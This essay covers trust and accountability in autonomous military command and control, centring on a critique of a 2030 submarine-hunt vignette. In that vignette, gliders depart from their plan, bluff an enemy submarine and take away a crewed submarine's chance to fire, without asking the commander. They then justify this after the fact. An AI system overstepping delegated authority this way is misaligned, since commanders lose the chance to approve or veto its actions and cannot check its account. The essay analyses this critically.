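# Autonomous command and control in military decision-making: scenarios, trust and accountability

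## What it means to trust a machine with command

Command and control (C2) is the authority to direct military forces, together with the people, procedures and systems commanders use to exercise it. In autonomous command and control, machines propose, rank or take some of the decisions that a commander and staff used to make, such as which aircraft to send or which report to believe. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person, back to the 1970s. Developers wrote the early systems rule by rule, but now mostly train them on data.

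Armed forces have also begun to let software act. In December 2020 an algorithm ran the sensors and tactical navigation on a US Air Force U-2 spy plane while a human pilot flew the aircraft. Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, called the algorithm the mission commander, according to Balis and O'Neill's *Trust in AI* (2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Whether an algorithm can be a commander depends on what command involves, and part of command has little to do with making good choices.

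In one example with no shooting, a coastal headquarters has a patrol aircraft searching a strait when a satellite image shows an unidentified ship 200 kilometres to the north. Someone has to decide whether to reroute the aircraft.

### Command, control and intent

Command is the authority to make a decision and the duty to answer for it. Control is the work of carrying it out. When an aircraft is redirected, for example, control includes passing the new heading, keeping other aircraft clear, and noticing that the fuel will run short. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) describes control as feedback, the flow of reports that lets a commander adjust. On that view, the crew controls the commander by reporting its fuel about as much as the commander controls the crew.

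Machines took over parts of control long ago. In 1996 the Marine Corps already accepted that only a computer could guide a missile in flight. Command is harder to hand over because responsibility comes with it. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) states that "while commanders can delegate authority, they cannot delegate responsibility." An officer who lets a subordinate reroute aircraft is still responsible for where they go. How this rule applies when the subordinate is a program is partly a legal question, and lawyers disagree about it.

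A superior passes down the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired end state that subordinates follow when the plan no longer fits. For the strait it might read, "No warship comes within a day's sailing of the port unseen, so that the convoy can leave on Friday." The Army wants the intent kept to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. The superior also issues rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. Here they might let the crew follow a ship but forbid them to fire unless fired upon. Delegated authority determines who may make a decision. If the duty officer at the headquarters may move aircraft anywhere outside a neighbour's airspace, the officer can send the aircraft north without asking a superior.

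In mission command, the superior sets the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate chooses how to act. Prussian reformers developed it after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, because they had concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. The US Army's favourite American example is a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up an opposing army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the method to him. Grant asked to see a plan, and Sherman wrote back within the week. He described his operations and restated the purpose in his own words, which let Grant check that Sherman had understood it.

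### Why speed pushes decisions towards machines

The usual argument for automating a headquarters starts from a model called the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The headquarters observes when the satellite image arrives. It orients when the staff work out what the ship probably is and what it means for the convoy. The duty officer decides to send the aircraft and acts by passing the order. The crew's first report then starts the cycle again.

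The model comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel whose briefings appear in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. Some writers credit it to another Air Force colonel, John Warden. Warden's own theory, which he summarises in *Airpower Reborn*, is about attacking an enemy as a system, at many points at once. Fadok's *John Boyd and John Warden* compares the two men's ideas and attributes the loop to Boyd.

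Going round the decision loop quickly matters because information goes stale. If the staff take 40 minutes to agree and the ship makes 20 knots, the aircraft sets off for a place that is now about 25 kilometres behind the ship. The U.S. Marine Corps argues that the damage compounds against an opponent who is also making decisions, because the slower side's actions fit the real situation less well with every turn. Balis and O'Neill add that once one side uses AI to decide faster, the other comes under pressure to do the same, whatever it thinks of the risks.

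Mission command was an earlier response to the pressure to decide quickly. *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, a Marine Corps Association article, connects Boyd's thinking with the Army's practice of delegating decisions to maintain tempo. Software can also speed up decisions, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more delegation. A headquarters that can see every aircraft on one screen and plan all the routes with a program may be tempted to take back choices it used to leave to the crews.

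The argument from speed is also stronger for some decisions than for others. In missile defence and cyber defence, the time available is often too short for any operator to use, and Balis and O'Neill find that governments have gone furthest in trusting automation in these fields. The duty officer with the patrol aircraft, however, has minutes. Although the Marine Corps values tempo, it ranks time second to uncertainty among the problems of command, and responding quickly to a misread situation does not reduce uncertainty.

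### How much to hand over

Alberts (2017), in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, treats all automation in a headquarters as a delegation of decision rights, meaning the right to decide some question. This view is helpful because much of the delegation happens without an order. For example, a programmer who sets the display to hide vessels under 15 metres has made a decision that used to belong to the staff.

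The patrol aircraft can show how far a headquarters might go.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the duty officer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Puts the ship, the aircraft and its fuel on one map | Works out the options and picks one | In the loop |
| Recommend | Ranks three new routes | Approves, changes or rejects the top one | In the loop |
| Act unless vetoed | Sends the new route after two minutes | Watches, and cancels if it looks wrong | On the loop |
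| Act alone | Sends the new route at once | Reads about it afterwards | Out of the loop |

A person in the loop must approve each action the machine takes. A person on the loop supervises the machine and can stop it. People out of the loop cannot intervene in time. Acting unless vetoed is also called command by negation, which navies have long practised between commanders and their subordinates.

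These lines are less firm than a table suggests. Suppose one officer supervises 40 aircraft and the software changes each route every ten minutes. The officer then has 15 seconds to review each change, so the power to veto is mostly nominal. An officer who has to approve every change has the same 15 seconds for each, and the aircraft have to wait for approval. Balis and O'Neill go further and call the distinction between supporting a decision and making one a reassuring illusion, because the software has already chosen what the person sees. That seems too strong as a general claim, since an officer who can radio the crew and ask what they see has a source the software did not filter. But they are right about cases where the officer has no such source or no time to use it.

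Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose grading AI's authority by risk. AI would act alone on routine matters, propose actions under supervision where the risk is moderate, and only support a human decision where the risk is high. However, the risk is not always apparent when the decision is made. Rerouting one aircraft looks routine and is easy to undo, since after two minutes at 600 kilometres an hour the crew has only 20 kilometres to fly back. But the move leaves the southern end of the strait empty, and if a submarine comes through there an hour later, a decision treated as routine will have had serious consequences.

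All of this concerns autonomy in the headquarters, which is easy to confuse with autonomy in a weapon. A missile that selects its own target is an autonomous weapon even if a general chose when to launch it. If a routing program sends out an aircraft whose crew do the flying, keep watch and control every weapon, the autonomy is entirely in the headquarters. Wood and colleagues discuss the two kinds of system separately and warn that a criticism of one does not always apply to the other. A faulty headquarters program can do harm more widely than a faulty weapon because it can misdirect every unit that takes orders from it, and the people who carry out those orders may not know that a machine shaped them.

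### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A duty officer working alone at night may follow software she distrusts because she has no staff to check it, while another who trusts it completely may plot the route by hand because she has time.

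Not everyone accepts the word "trust" for machines. Trust between people usually includes a belief in the other's goodwill, and a program has none. Balis and O'Neill report the view that nobody needs to trust an AI, since engineers can build it for accountability and others can hold people to account for its failures. They still use the word, but without requiring goodwill. To them, trusting a machine means having positive expectations of how it will behave. That narrower sense is enough for most of what follows.

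Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a system as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Suppose, for illustration, that the routing software picks the better route 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in storms, that the duty officer alone manages 75 per cent in either, and that half the days are stormy. An officer who always accepts the software's choice is right 75 per cent of the time, as is one who never does. An officer who accepts it in clear weather and overrules it in storms is right 82.5 per cent of the time. The gain comes entirely from knowing when the software is reliable. Lee and See would call this resolution, meaning that trust rises and falls with the machine's capability.

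Miscalibrated trust has two familiar forms. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. For example, an officer might leave a ship labelled as a trawler by the software after a crew radios that they can see missile launchers on it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An officer who once saw the software send an aircraft into a squall might plot every later route by hand, even in clear weather.

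People who limit their use of an autonomous system are not always averse to it. NASA's engineers made little use of the autonomy built into the early Mars rovers, which Balis and O'Neill count as under-use. But nobody can retrieve a stranded rover, so a person might sensibly want more than good average performance. It also matters how much freedom the machine has. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) separates what a system can do unaided from what it may decide for itself. Giving a weak system wide freedom results in over-trust, while tightly restricting a capable one wastes much of what it can do.

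### The trust that mission command needs

Calibration deals with competence. The trust that mission command depends on also includes competence, but it is mutual. According to the U.S. Army, subordinates show more initiative when they believe their commander trusts them and will stand by the outcome of their decisions. Commanders delegate more to people whose judgement they have seen. In C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019), Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, described mission command as "a management of trust" and observed that optimised algorithms keep moving choice away from the individual.

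A routing program does not hold back for fear that its commander will disown it, and it has no career to lose if it sends an aircraft the wrong way, so only the commander has something at stake. People often respond by placing their trust in a person connected with the machine. French parachute regiments lost confidence in their equipment when the army brought in machines to pack the parachutes. A retired French colonel told Balis and O'Neill that the army restored it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute picked at random from those it had packed. The soldiers trusted a person who shared their danger. It is hard to see who could take a similar risk for a program that plans a campaign.

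Soldiers also place a more limited kind of trust in each other, which a machine might earn more easily. When units that have never met must fight together, the Army tells commanders to assume a basic level of competence because the units share training and doctrine. Testing and certification could perhaps justify the same assumption about software. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system, which Krause quotes, already requires more than basic competence, since the machine must be "capable of understanding high-level intent and direction". The patrol aircraft would have to see that its search pattern no longer serves the convoy and abandon the pattern, even though nobody has cancelled the order.

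Tests can show whether software reads intent reliably, and old judgments about this become outdated. In 1996, for example, the U.S. Marine Corps warned against replacing "the person who can think with the machine that cannot". Responsibility does not depend on the state of the technology in the same way. Even if a program read intent better than any officer, a human commander would still have to answer for what it did.

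### What a scenario can show

Much writing about future command uses scenarios, often broken into vignettes, short fictional episodes that show how a system would be used. The Marine Corps opens its manual with one. A battalion commander, pleased with a screen that shows him every platoon, zooms in and orders one platoon up a small valley that looks like a perfect approach. The lieutenant on the ground finds the valley full of thorns, and her scouts have already spotted a better route 200 yards ahead.

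The story illustrates a choice commanders face, because a screen that shows each platoon encourages them to steer each one. It is not evidence of what would happen, since the author decided what went wrong. Another author could have had the commander use the same screen to save the platoon from an ambush. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. For example, a plan with five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely to work, succeeds about one time in three.

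A scenario's premises are the part to question. One writer has imagined a submarine hunt in 2030 in which machines do everything until the crew of a submarine read the final message. The writer had to decide which orders allowed the machines to act and when a person became involved, and readers can dispute those decisions. Trials would have to show whether the sensors could keep track of a submarine in a winter sea.

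## A submarine hunt in 2030 run by machines

Noel Derwort, of Australia's Department of Defence, tells the story of the 2030 submarine hunt in "Trusted Autonomous Command and Control", a ten-page chapter in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (2018), edited by Abbass, Scholz and Reid. The chapter opens and closes with a vignette of the hunt. In between, Derwort gives a partly real, partly invented history of how armed forces came to let machines run such a hunt.

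### The hunt

In August 2030 an underwater glider is trailing a submarine in the Indian Ocean, 1,175 kilometres south-south-west of the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, an Australian territory. Gliders are small uncrewed craft that move by changing their buoyancy instead of turning a propeller. This one adjusts its settings to track the submarine better and sends a brief encrypted signal to another glider nearby, which surfaces and passes the report to a drone overhead. The drone relays it to the command and control centre, where software recalculates positions for the whole surveillance network so that the gliders can keep tracking the submarine without leaving a gap in coverage elsewhere.

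Moving the gliders disrupts the plans for supplying and maintaining them, so the software revises those plans and orders equipment moved. Because of the submarine's identity, the software also prepares for a possible attack by assigning particular loads to a supply flight and opening a line in the next air tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft to missions. Finally, it sends a message to an Australian submarine about to start a patrol, whose crew are the first people to read any of the software's output.

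By late August the hunt has moved to about 1,250 kilometres from the islands. A glider identifies the target as hostile and commands the others into a pattern that herds it. The target is slightly faster than the gliders, but its captain repeats certain manoeuvres and they learn to anticipate them. The gliders direct the Australian submarine to a place where the layering of the water will help it lie in ambush.

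When the enemy submarine enters the ideal position for the Australians to fire, one glider openly broadcasts the enemy's position and imitates an Australian submarine tracking the enemy with active sonar. The enemy captain turns away, and the slower gliders keep up the pretence between them until the enemy submarine has left the area.

At the debrief someone asks why the gliders drove the submarine off instead of attacking. The glider reports that it exercised "mission command" and departed from its plan because it had found a course of action that better served the operation and the wider strategy. Derwort calls the answer "both a shock and a revelation", and in the last line declares that trusted autonomous command and control is here to stay.

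### Who takes each decision

Derwort states in one sentence that all actions up to the submarine's message were within the required authorities, the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the commander's list of what intelligence to watch for. The table labels these together as "standing orders".

| Decision | Who or what takes it | Authority in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the submarine more closely | The glider trailing it | Standing orders |
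| Surface and relay the report | A neighbouring glider | Standing orders |
| Move the rest of the network | Software at the command centre | Standing orders |
| Change supply plans and order equipment moved | Software at the command centre | Standing orders |
| Prepare aircraft and loads for a possible attack | Software, prompted by the submarine's identity | Standing orders |
| Respond to the message | The Australian submarine's crew | Not stated, presumably the captain's own |
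| Declare the target hostile | A glider | Not stated |
| Herd the target | A glider commanding the others | Not stated |
| Send the Australian submarine to an ambush position | The gliders | Not stated |
| Reveal the target and imitate an Australian submarine | One glider, helped by the others | "Mission command", claimed at the debrief |
| Leave the area | The enemy captain | The captain's own |

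The scenario relies heavily on the bundle. Rules of engagement don't authorize anyone to move spare parts or commit an aircraft, and a statement of intent doesn't settle who may spend what on an operation. In a working headquarters, somebody would have to grant each of these decision rights separately, and a staff officer who found the supply flight reloaded would want to know who had granted the right to do it.

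The table leaves out one decision because Derwort mentions it only in passing. Preparations for an attack build on "non-kinetic actions already in train", which in military usage could mean jamming or a cyberattack. So the machines may have acted against a foreign state's submarine before any person has read a message.

The bearing and distance put the submarine more than 2,000 kilometres from the Australian mainland, on the high seas, where foreign warships are free to sail. Derwort never says whether Australia is at war. Preparing an attack is routine in wartime, but in peacetime a government would normally expect to hear about it first.

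People reappear in the second half of the table, where the Australian captain commands a crewed warship and presumably decides when to fire. The gliders choose where the ship waits, then alert the enemy without the captain's consent, which removes the chance to fire. Critics of military autonomy usually worry about a different problem, that a machine will shoot without a person's consent.

### The invented road to 2030

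The history from 2018 on was a forecast, since the latest web pages Derwort cites date from July 2016. It begins with an offshoot of Islamic State that is losing to a much better armed coalition. The group builds a system that warns its fighters of likely air strikes. A later version sends followers messages telling them to carry out attacks, and the followers don't know that software wrote the messages. The group's leaders, who ignore the laws of war anyway, give the system full authority. Coalition forces notice the change in behaviour early in 2019 but take longer to find the cause. American and Russian intelligence services then race to counter the system and build their own, as the victors of 1945 raced to get German rockets.

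In 2025 a Chinese frigate meets a Japanese destroyer during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea. An overzealous junior Chinese officer prepares an anti-ship missile for launch, and a mistake in the procedure launches it. The destroyer's automatic defences stop it. Someone on the destroyer then makes a mistake that causes its gun to fire a full load of 20 rounds in under a minute, sinking the frigate. Each country's inquiry blames the other, but both conclude that the weapons and defences would have prevented the incident if the crews had let them operate autonomously.

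In 2028, China announces "Dragon Dome", a fully autonomous defence system for a whole region, arguing that only such a system can rule out human mistakes. It accuses the United States and Russia of already having built their own. In 2029, the United States acknowledges that it has one and has shared it with Australia and other allies. The US description is vague but includes autonomous destruction of targets, command by negation, and "absolute" adherence to the boundaries of the operating area and the rules of engagement.

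### Why each side builds

Human error drives the first half of this history. Derwort also blames human error for a real case, the airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, and suggests that fuller use of the ship's automation might have saved it. Within the story, the frigate is a stronger case for automation than the Vincennes, but it is not evidence about the real world because Derwort invented the findings of both inquiries. Even within the story, those findings support a more modest remedy, a safety interlock that stops a junior officer from launching a missile by accident but leaves the decision to launch with people.

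The history also contains three sets of human blunders and no machine failures. To choose between crews and software, a navy would need to know the error rate of each and how often each would be deciding. Suppose crews make a fatal mistake once in 10,000 encounters and software once in 50,000. If a network of cheap sensors produces ten times as many encounters, the software will make twice as many fatal mistakes as the crews did, even though its error rate is one fifth of theirs.

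Rivalry drives the second half. Derwort paraphrases the reasoning of 2029 as "we have to, they have" and compares it to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If, for example, each power scores 3 when neither builds an autonomous system, 1 when both do, and 0 when only its rival does, the outcome depends on the score for building alone.

If building alone scores 4, each power does better by building, no matter what the other does, so both build and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if neither built. If building alone scores only 2, perhaps because the system is expensive and frightens allies, each power does best to copy its rival. There are then two equilibria, one where both build and one where neither does. The race starts only if one side believes the other has begun, and reliable inspection might prevent it. "They have, so we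 have to" is true in both cases, so it doesn't prove that the race was unavoidable. The story suggests why inspection would be hard. China acts on an accusation that the United States has not yet confirmed, and software is much harder to count from a satellite than missile silos.

A third reason gets much less space but is probably the best. In Derwort's scenario, Australia starts the glider network in the early 2020s because submarines in the region are multiplying faster than Australia and its allies can buy ships and aircraft to watch them. Gliders are cheap and have a long range, which suits the large area of ocean to be watched. This argument doesn't depend on a blunder or a hostile superpower, but it only supports using machines to watch. Justifying machines that command would also require showing that people couldn't direct so many sensors, and Derwort doesn't argue for that claim.

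### A defence research programme and an open letter

The volume came out of a government programme. Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, writes in the foreword that Defence sponsored its open publication to bring Australian research on trusted autonomous systems up to a world-class standard. Defence planned a research centre to follow. Defence's science agency paid to make the book free to read and employed two of the three editors. Zelinsky also writes that the book does not take an advocacy stance, and the contents partly support this. In the chapter just before Derwort's, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu prove, under formal assumptions, that a machine that is both autonomous and creative, as Derwort's gliders are at the end, will tend to be untrustworthy in the eyes of a fully informed rational observer.

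In *Autonomy Resilience*, a set of slides, Scholz, one of the editors, traces the idea of spreading command across a whole network back to 1999, under the name Ubiquitous Command and Control. The concept's principles include devolving decisions, using automated decision-makers and distributing control. Scholz also notes as a weakness that software trained to read one collection of handwritten digits did poorly on digits from another. In the submarine hunt, the identity of the contact triggers preparations for an attack, so a similar failure with underwater sound would be serious.

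The programme's first symposium took place in July 2015, the same month AI researchers released the open letter that Derwort quotes at the start of the chapter. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reports that Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the letter at a conference in Buenos Aires, with more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from other people. The letter also had a link to Australia, as the press release in Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015) has a Sydney dateline.

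Derwort quotes the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) but omits, without marking the gap, two sentences on how such weapons would reach terrorists and warlords and would suit assassination. The omission is curious because Derwort's own story starts with an armed group, which the great powers then copy. The letter's signatories expected the opposite order, with great powers building the weapons and armed groups acquiring them later.

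The quotation also ends before the signatories ask for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The signatories and Derwort both assume that once one major power goes ahead with such weapons, the others will follow. The signatories conclude that governments should stop the first one, while Derwort concludes that AI weapons are "a likely outcome". Derwort compares the letter to the 1945 petition in which Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues urged President Truman to think carefully before using the atomic bomb.

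A ban on autonomous weapons might not have covered the gliders. The Future of Life Institute defines such weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention, and Derwort's gliders do not fire anything. Most of what they and the command centre do is automated headquarters work, which a treaty on weapons might not regulate. The American system of 2029 destroys targets by itself, so a ban would be more likely to cover it.

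### Whether the gliders broke their orders

The gliders departed from their plan, but that doesn't mean they broke the rules of engagement. Derwort doesn't include the text of either the rules or the commander's intent, so the ending can be read in more than one way.

It could be lawful initiative. Rules of engagement normally permit force without requiring it, so a unit that achieves its purpose by bluffing still complies with them. By its own account, the glider also put the "directed strategic endstate" ahead of its own task, as a good lieutenant should under mission command. The bluff was probably lawful too. The laws of war allow ruses such as decoys and false signals, but forbid faking a protected status, such as by posing as a hospital ship.

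It could also be a breach, because navies may restrict acts short of firing. Active sonar is an obvious candidate, since a captain who hears it at close range may take it for the start of an attack. The glider also revealed to the enemy that an Australian submarine was close by. If the orders reserved that disclosure to a commander or to the submarine's own captain, the glider broke them, even though the result was good.

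The story is most consistent with a gap in the orders. The debrief would have become an inquiry if the rules had clearly forbidden the deception, and nobody would have been shocked if the orders had clearly covered it. Apparently nobody had considered who should choose between sinking a submarine and scaring it away. The promise of "absolute" adherence to the rules doesn't solve this problem. Software can check a boundary on a chart exactly, but deciding whether a submarine's behaviour shows hostile intent takes judgement. Even perfect obedience leaves a wide range of permitted actions, including some the commander never expected.

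It therefore matters what the commander could have known, and when. This hunt is slow, whereas the usual reason for leaving people out is lack of time. The two positions Derwort gives are about 75 kilometres apart. Gliders in service today typically make about half a knot, or 22 kilometres a day, so a glider would need more than three days to cover that distance. Preparations for an attack wait for the next air tasking order. The gliders can already report, since one surfaced to do so in the opening vignette. A commander could have learned that the target now counted as hostile, that the gliders were herding it, and that they had sent a crewed submarine to lie in wait.

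Only the last step may have been too quick for a person to be consulted. An enemy submarine might stay in the perfect position for only a few minutes, and a glider that surfaced then to contact headquarters could give itself away. But the gliders had arranged the ambush in advance, and the bluff required several of them to act together. Unless they planned the bluff at the last moment, they had time to tell headquarters that they might drive the submarine off.

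The American system supposedly allows command by negation, but a commander can't forbid something without knowing that it is about to happen. Another chapter of the volume suggests that the missing step was a reply. In their introduction, Abbass and colleagues summarise the chapter's version of mission command for machines as an exchange in which one agent states its intent and the other replies with a plan. Sherman sent Grant such a reply in 1864, but the gliders never send one. They could have been ordered to report any change from attack to expulsion, wait half an hour for an answer and keep trailing if none came. The wait would have mattered little in a hunt that lasted for days.

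Staff could also have tried to learn beforehand how the gliders would behave. In *Autonomous systems auftragstaktik and governance*, a 2019 article on the Australian Defence website The Forge, Mark McCallum argues that trust between commanders rests on many routine procedures, such as recruiting standards, qualifications and regular tests of competence. He would put learning machines through similar checks and retest them as they change. The gliders learn the enemy captain's habits during the hunt, so by the end they differ somewhat from any version tested beforehand. Derwort moves from the American announcement to trust without describing any trials.

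The debrief doesn't make up for this. The staff apparently accept the glider's explanation of its choice, but to check whether it was true, they would need a record of the options the glider considered and how it ranked them. Who would have been accountable if the choice had gone wrong is a separate, legal question.

### The story and the record up to December 2026

Most of the political forecasts have failed or have not yet come due.

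| Date in the story | What happens in it | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | An armed group automates its warnings and attack messages, and great powers copy it | No known case. The US military had already begun Project Maven, which used AI to sort drone video, in 2017 |
| Early 2020s | Australia develops a network of gliders that tracks submarines | Australia was still fitting out uncrewed boats and submarines for the work |
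| 2025 | A Japanese destroyer sinks a Chinese frigate by mistake | No sinking. A Chinese destroyer hit a Chinese coast guard ship while the two were chasing a Philippine vessel |
| By 2027 | American forces have left the Philippines | They had access to more bases there than in 2018 |
| 2028 | China announces Dragon Dome | Not yet due. The United States announced a missile shield called Golden Dome in 2025 |
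| 2029 | The United States shares its system with allies, among them a reunified Korea and a separate England and Scotland | Not yet due. Korea was still divided and the United Kingdom was not |

The forecast of a surveillance network has held up better, though it is Britain that is building the closest match. Naval News' *UK Launches £90M ‘Atlantic Net’ Project to Protect Undersea Cables* (2026) reproduces a Royal Navy announcement of autonomous sensors and uncrewed craft across the North Atlantic, intended to give warships and crewed submarines earlier warning. *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months* (Allison, 2026) reports that the network should enter service in 2027 after two years of development, about half the usual time. Derwort expected such networks several years too early, but may still be right that one will be operating in 2030. The announcement describes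 Atlantic Net as "directed by the Royal Navy", and captains who receive its warnings still decide how to respond.

Australia has several craft that could take part in this scenario. The Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) announced new payloads for the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surface vessel, and for two uncrewed submarines, Ghost Shark and Speartooth. Some of the payloads were to take part in an exercise off San Diego with Britain and the United States. Officials expect Ghost Shark to work in tandem with the crewed fleet, according to CNA's *Australia's new 'Ghost Shark' submarines to carry aerial drones, sea mines* (2026), but that role falls short of telling a crewed submarine where to lie in ambush.

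Derwort's ending has a parallel in the Bluebottle. Arthur (2026), in *Australia preps Bluebottle USV for submarine-hunting role*, quotes the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, who wants adversaries to treat the sight of one as "a signal to get out of our ocean". Unlike in Derwort's ending, a minister chose this message, publicly and in advance.

Gliders mostly collect data for forecasts of underwater conditions. The US Navy's oceanographic office wants more than 50 of them deployed around the world for this purpose, according to *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026). Their low speed is a serious problem for Derwort's scenario. A submarine moving at only four knots covers nearly 180 kilometres a day, eight times as far as a glider, which is much more than the "slight speed advantage" Derwort gives it. If a glider could hear the submarine from 10 kilometres away, the submarine would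 cross its whole listening area in under three hours. With enough gliders in the right places, one could hand the target on to the next, but they couldn't herd it.

A trial in 2026 came closer to the opening vignette. Seapower Magazine's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026) carries a press release from Anduril, an American defence company, about a demonstration with Australian, British and American equipment. Sonar on the seabed detected an uncrewed underwater vehicle in a channel, and software passed the track to the US Navy's command system without an operator. Seconds later a person saw it on a screen and could decide how to respond. A channel is much easier to watch than the open ocean, and the company was describing its own product. Still, the trial shows that a network can raise an alarm without an operator and involve a person almost at once, so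 the technology did not require Derwort to wait until the end of the chain.

### Which assumptions the conclusion needs

Much of the story, including the quantum encryption, the break-up of the European Union and the reunified Korea, could be removed without affecting the conclusion. The armed group and the frigate matter more, because they explain why the public of 2029 accepts autonomous command, but a government short of ships would want the gliders anyway. The forecast that navies will build such networks depends on cheap sensors, large seas and rivals with more submarines. Those conditions hold now, and the British government's project is a response to them.

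Derwort also concludes that the systems have earned trust. This further assumes that the sensors keep track of the submarine and identify it correctly, that messages get through, and that the software weighs strategy against its immediate task better than the staff who wrote the plan. It is now easy to imagine software that drafts plans and compares them with a written intent, but harder to imagine slow gliders tracking a quiet submarine across an ocean.

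The plan also depends on the enemy captain reacting as the gliders predict, an assumption that is easy to miss because the story says so little about him. Abbass and colleagues see restraint as the main promise of Derwort's story. Losing a machine costs only money, so it can respond more gently than frightened people would. That is a reasonable hope for the gliders, but there were frightened people in both submarines. A captain who suddenly hears active sonar might fire along its bearing, and the Australian crew waiting nearby might then have had to fight. The gliders would have made the same choice for the same reasons and could have given the same explanation at the debrief, but the staff probably wouldn't have called it mission command.

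Even a real success of this kind would prove little, because a system that got such decisions right only half the time would still end half its hunts well. Other writers have assumed similar technology but left the decision to the commander.

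## Scenarios in which a commander keeps the decision

*Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Laurens Visser, 2026), written from within the Australian Defence Force, describes three operations in which aircraft and missiles adapt by themselves and an officer decides whether to use force. The machines have a smaller role than in Derwort's submarine hunt, where they end up choosing what the operation should achieve.

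### Three air operations

Two F-35A fighters are flying to attack a hardened building with long-range cruise missiles when they lose most of their communications. Their computers keep combining sensor readings into one picture of the threats. The pilots may continue, turn back or take another task. They weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk to people near the target, then continue on a less exposed route. Before launching the missiles, they check that the changes the software has made still fit the commander's intent. They trust the software because they have trained with it for a long time and displays show its status and logic.

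After launch, each missile refines its own approach and aim point, and the fighters leave with their transmitters off. This type of missile can fly more than 900 kilometres, which takes about an hour. If a bus stops beside the building during that hour, nobody in the scenario can call the missile off. The pilots are in the loop only for the launch, as crews firing cruise missiles often have been.

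Another operation pairs F-35As with Ghost Bats, uncrewed jets that fly in formation with them, to suppress an enemy's air defences. When a new threat appears, a Ghost Bat recommends a different formation and new tasks for the sensors. The mission commander, in one of the F-35As, compares the advice with the mission's priorities, sets limits and lets the Ghost Bats choose their own small manoeuvres. Only the commander can authorise the use of weapons. Visser expects trust to come from repeated training together, consistent behaviour and an indicator of the software's confidence. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls such an arrangement a short tether, because a pilot nearby can give the aircraft more or less freedom as the situation changes.

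In the last operation, an uncrewed Triton and a crewed Peregrine watch an archipelago. Hostile warships arrive, scatter and vary their emissions. The Triton redirects its sensors in response to what they detect, while the Peregrine combines data from several sources and flags vessels for closer attention. The officer in charge considers how reliable the reports are, whether an attack would be proportionate and whether to gather more information, and may then refer the matter to higher command for a strike. Trust depends on indicators of track quality, explanations of the software's priorities and earlier rehearsals.

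Visser lists reliable sensors among the article's assumptions, and no machine makes a mistake in any of the three operations. The surveillance story depends on this most. Suppose the archipelago holds 200 vessels, five of them warships, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will tag about 15 vessels as warships, and about ten of those will be fishing boats or ferries. An indicator of track quality may not reveal these errors, since sensors can track a misclassified ferry well. The officer could send someone to look, but nothing in the story requires it.

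The officer also reviews the Triton's priorities only after it has changed them. Yet Visser puts setting priorities first among the tasks that need a person, because what matters most depends on politics, personalities and much else. If the Triton's sensors had left a strait to follow a decoy, the officer would have good pictures of the decoy but none of the strait.

### An order with a limit in it

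*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy missiles rule out evacuation by air, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in a driverless ground vehicle. Its software offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, an off-road track partly under trees, and a well-hidden path so steep that the vehicle might run out of energy.

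The commander chooses the track and gives a spoken order. The vehicle is to put concealment ahead of speed and report if its exposure rises above normal limits. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must tell the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle then repeats the mission, the route and the main limits, much as Sherman did for Grant.

Dust on the dry track soon makes the vehicle easier to see. The vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and reports the change. Further on, a fallen tree blocks the way, and going round it adds 7 per cent. The message about the detour doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour at once. The commander receives the report when the vehicle is partway round and approves the detour. The soldier reaches the surgeons alive.

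In what Hepworth and colleagues call "human command, AI-supported control", the commander decides the mission's purpose, how much risk to accept and when to report, while the vehicle works out how to get there. They offer this as a replacement for meaningful human control, the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power to determine and answer for a use of force. They read that standard as requiring direct oversight and a chance to intervene, which need a radio link that an enemy can jam. The contrast may be overdrawn, because the common elements they list for the standard include training, testing and accountability, which an army can provide without a live link.

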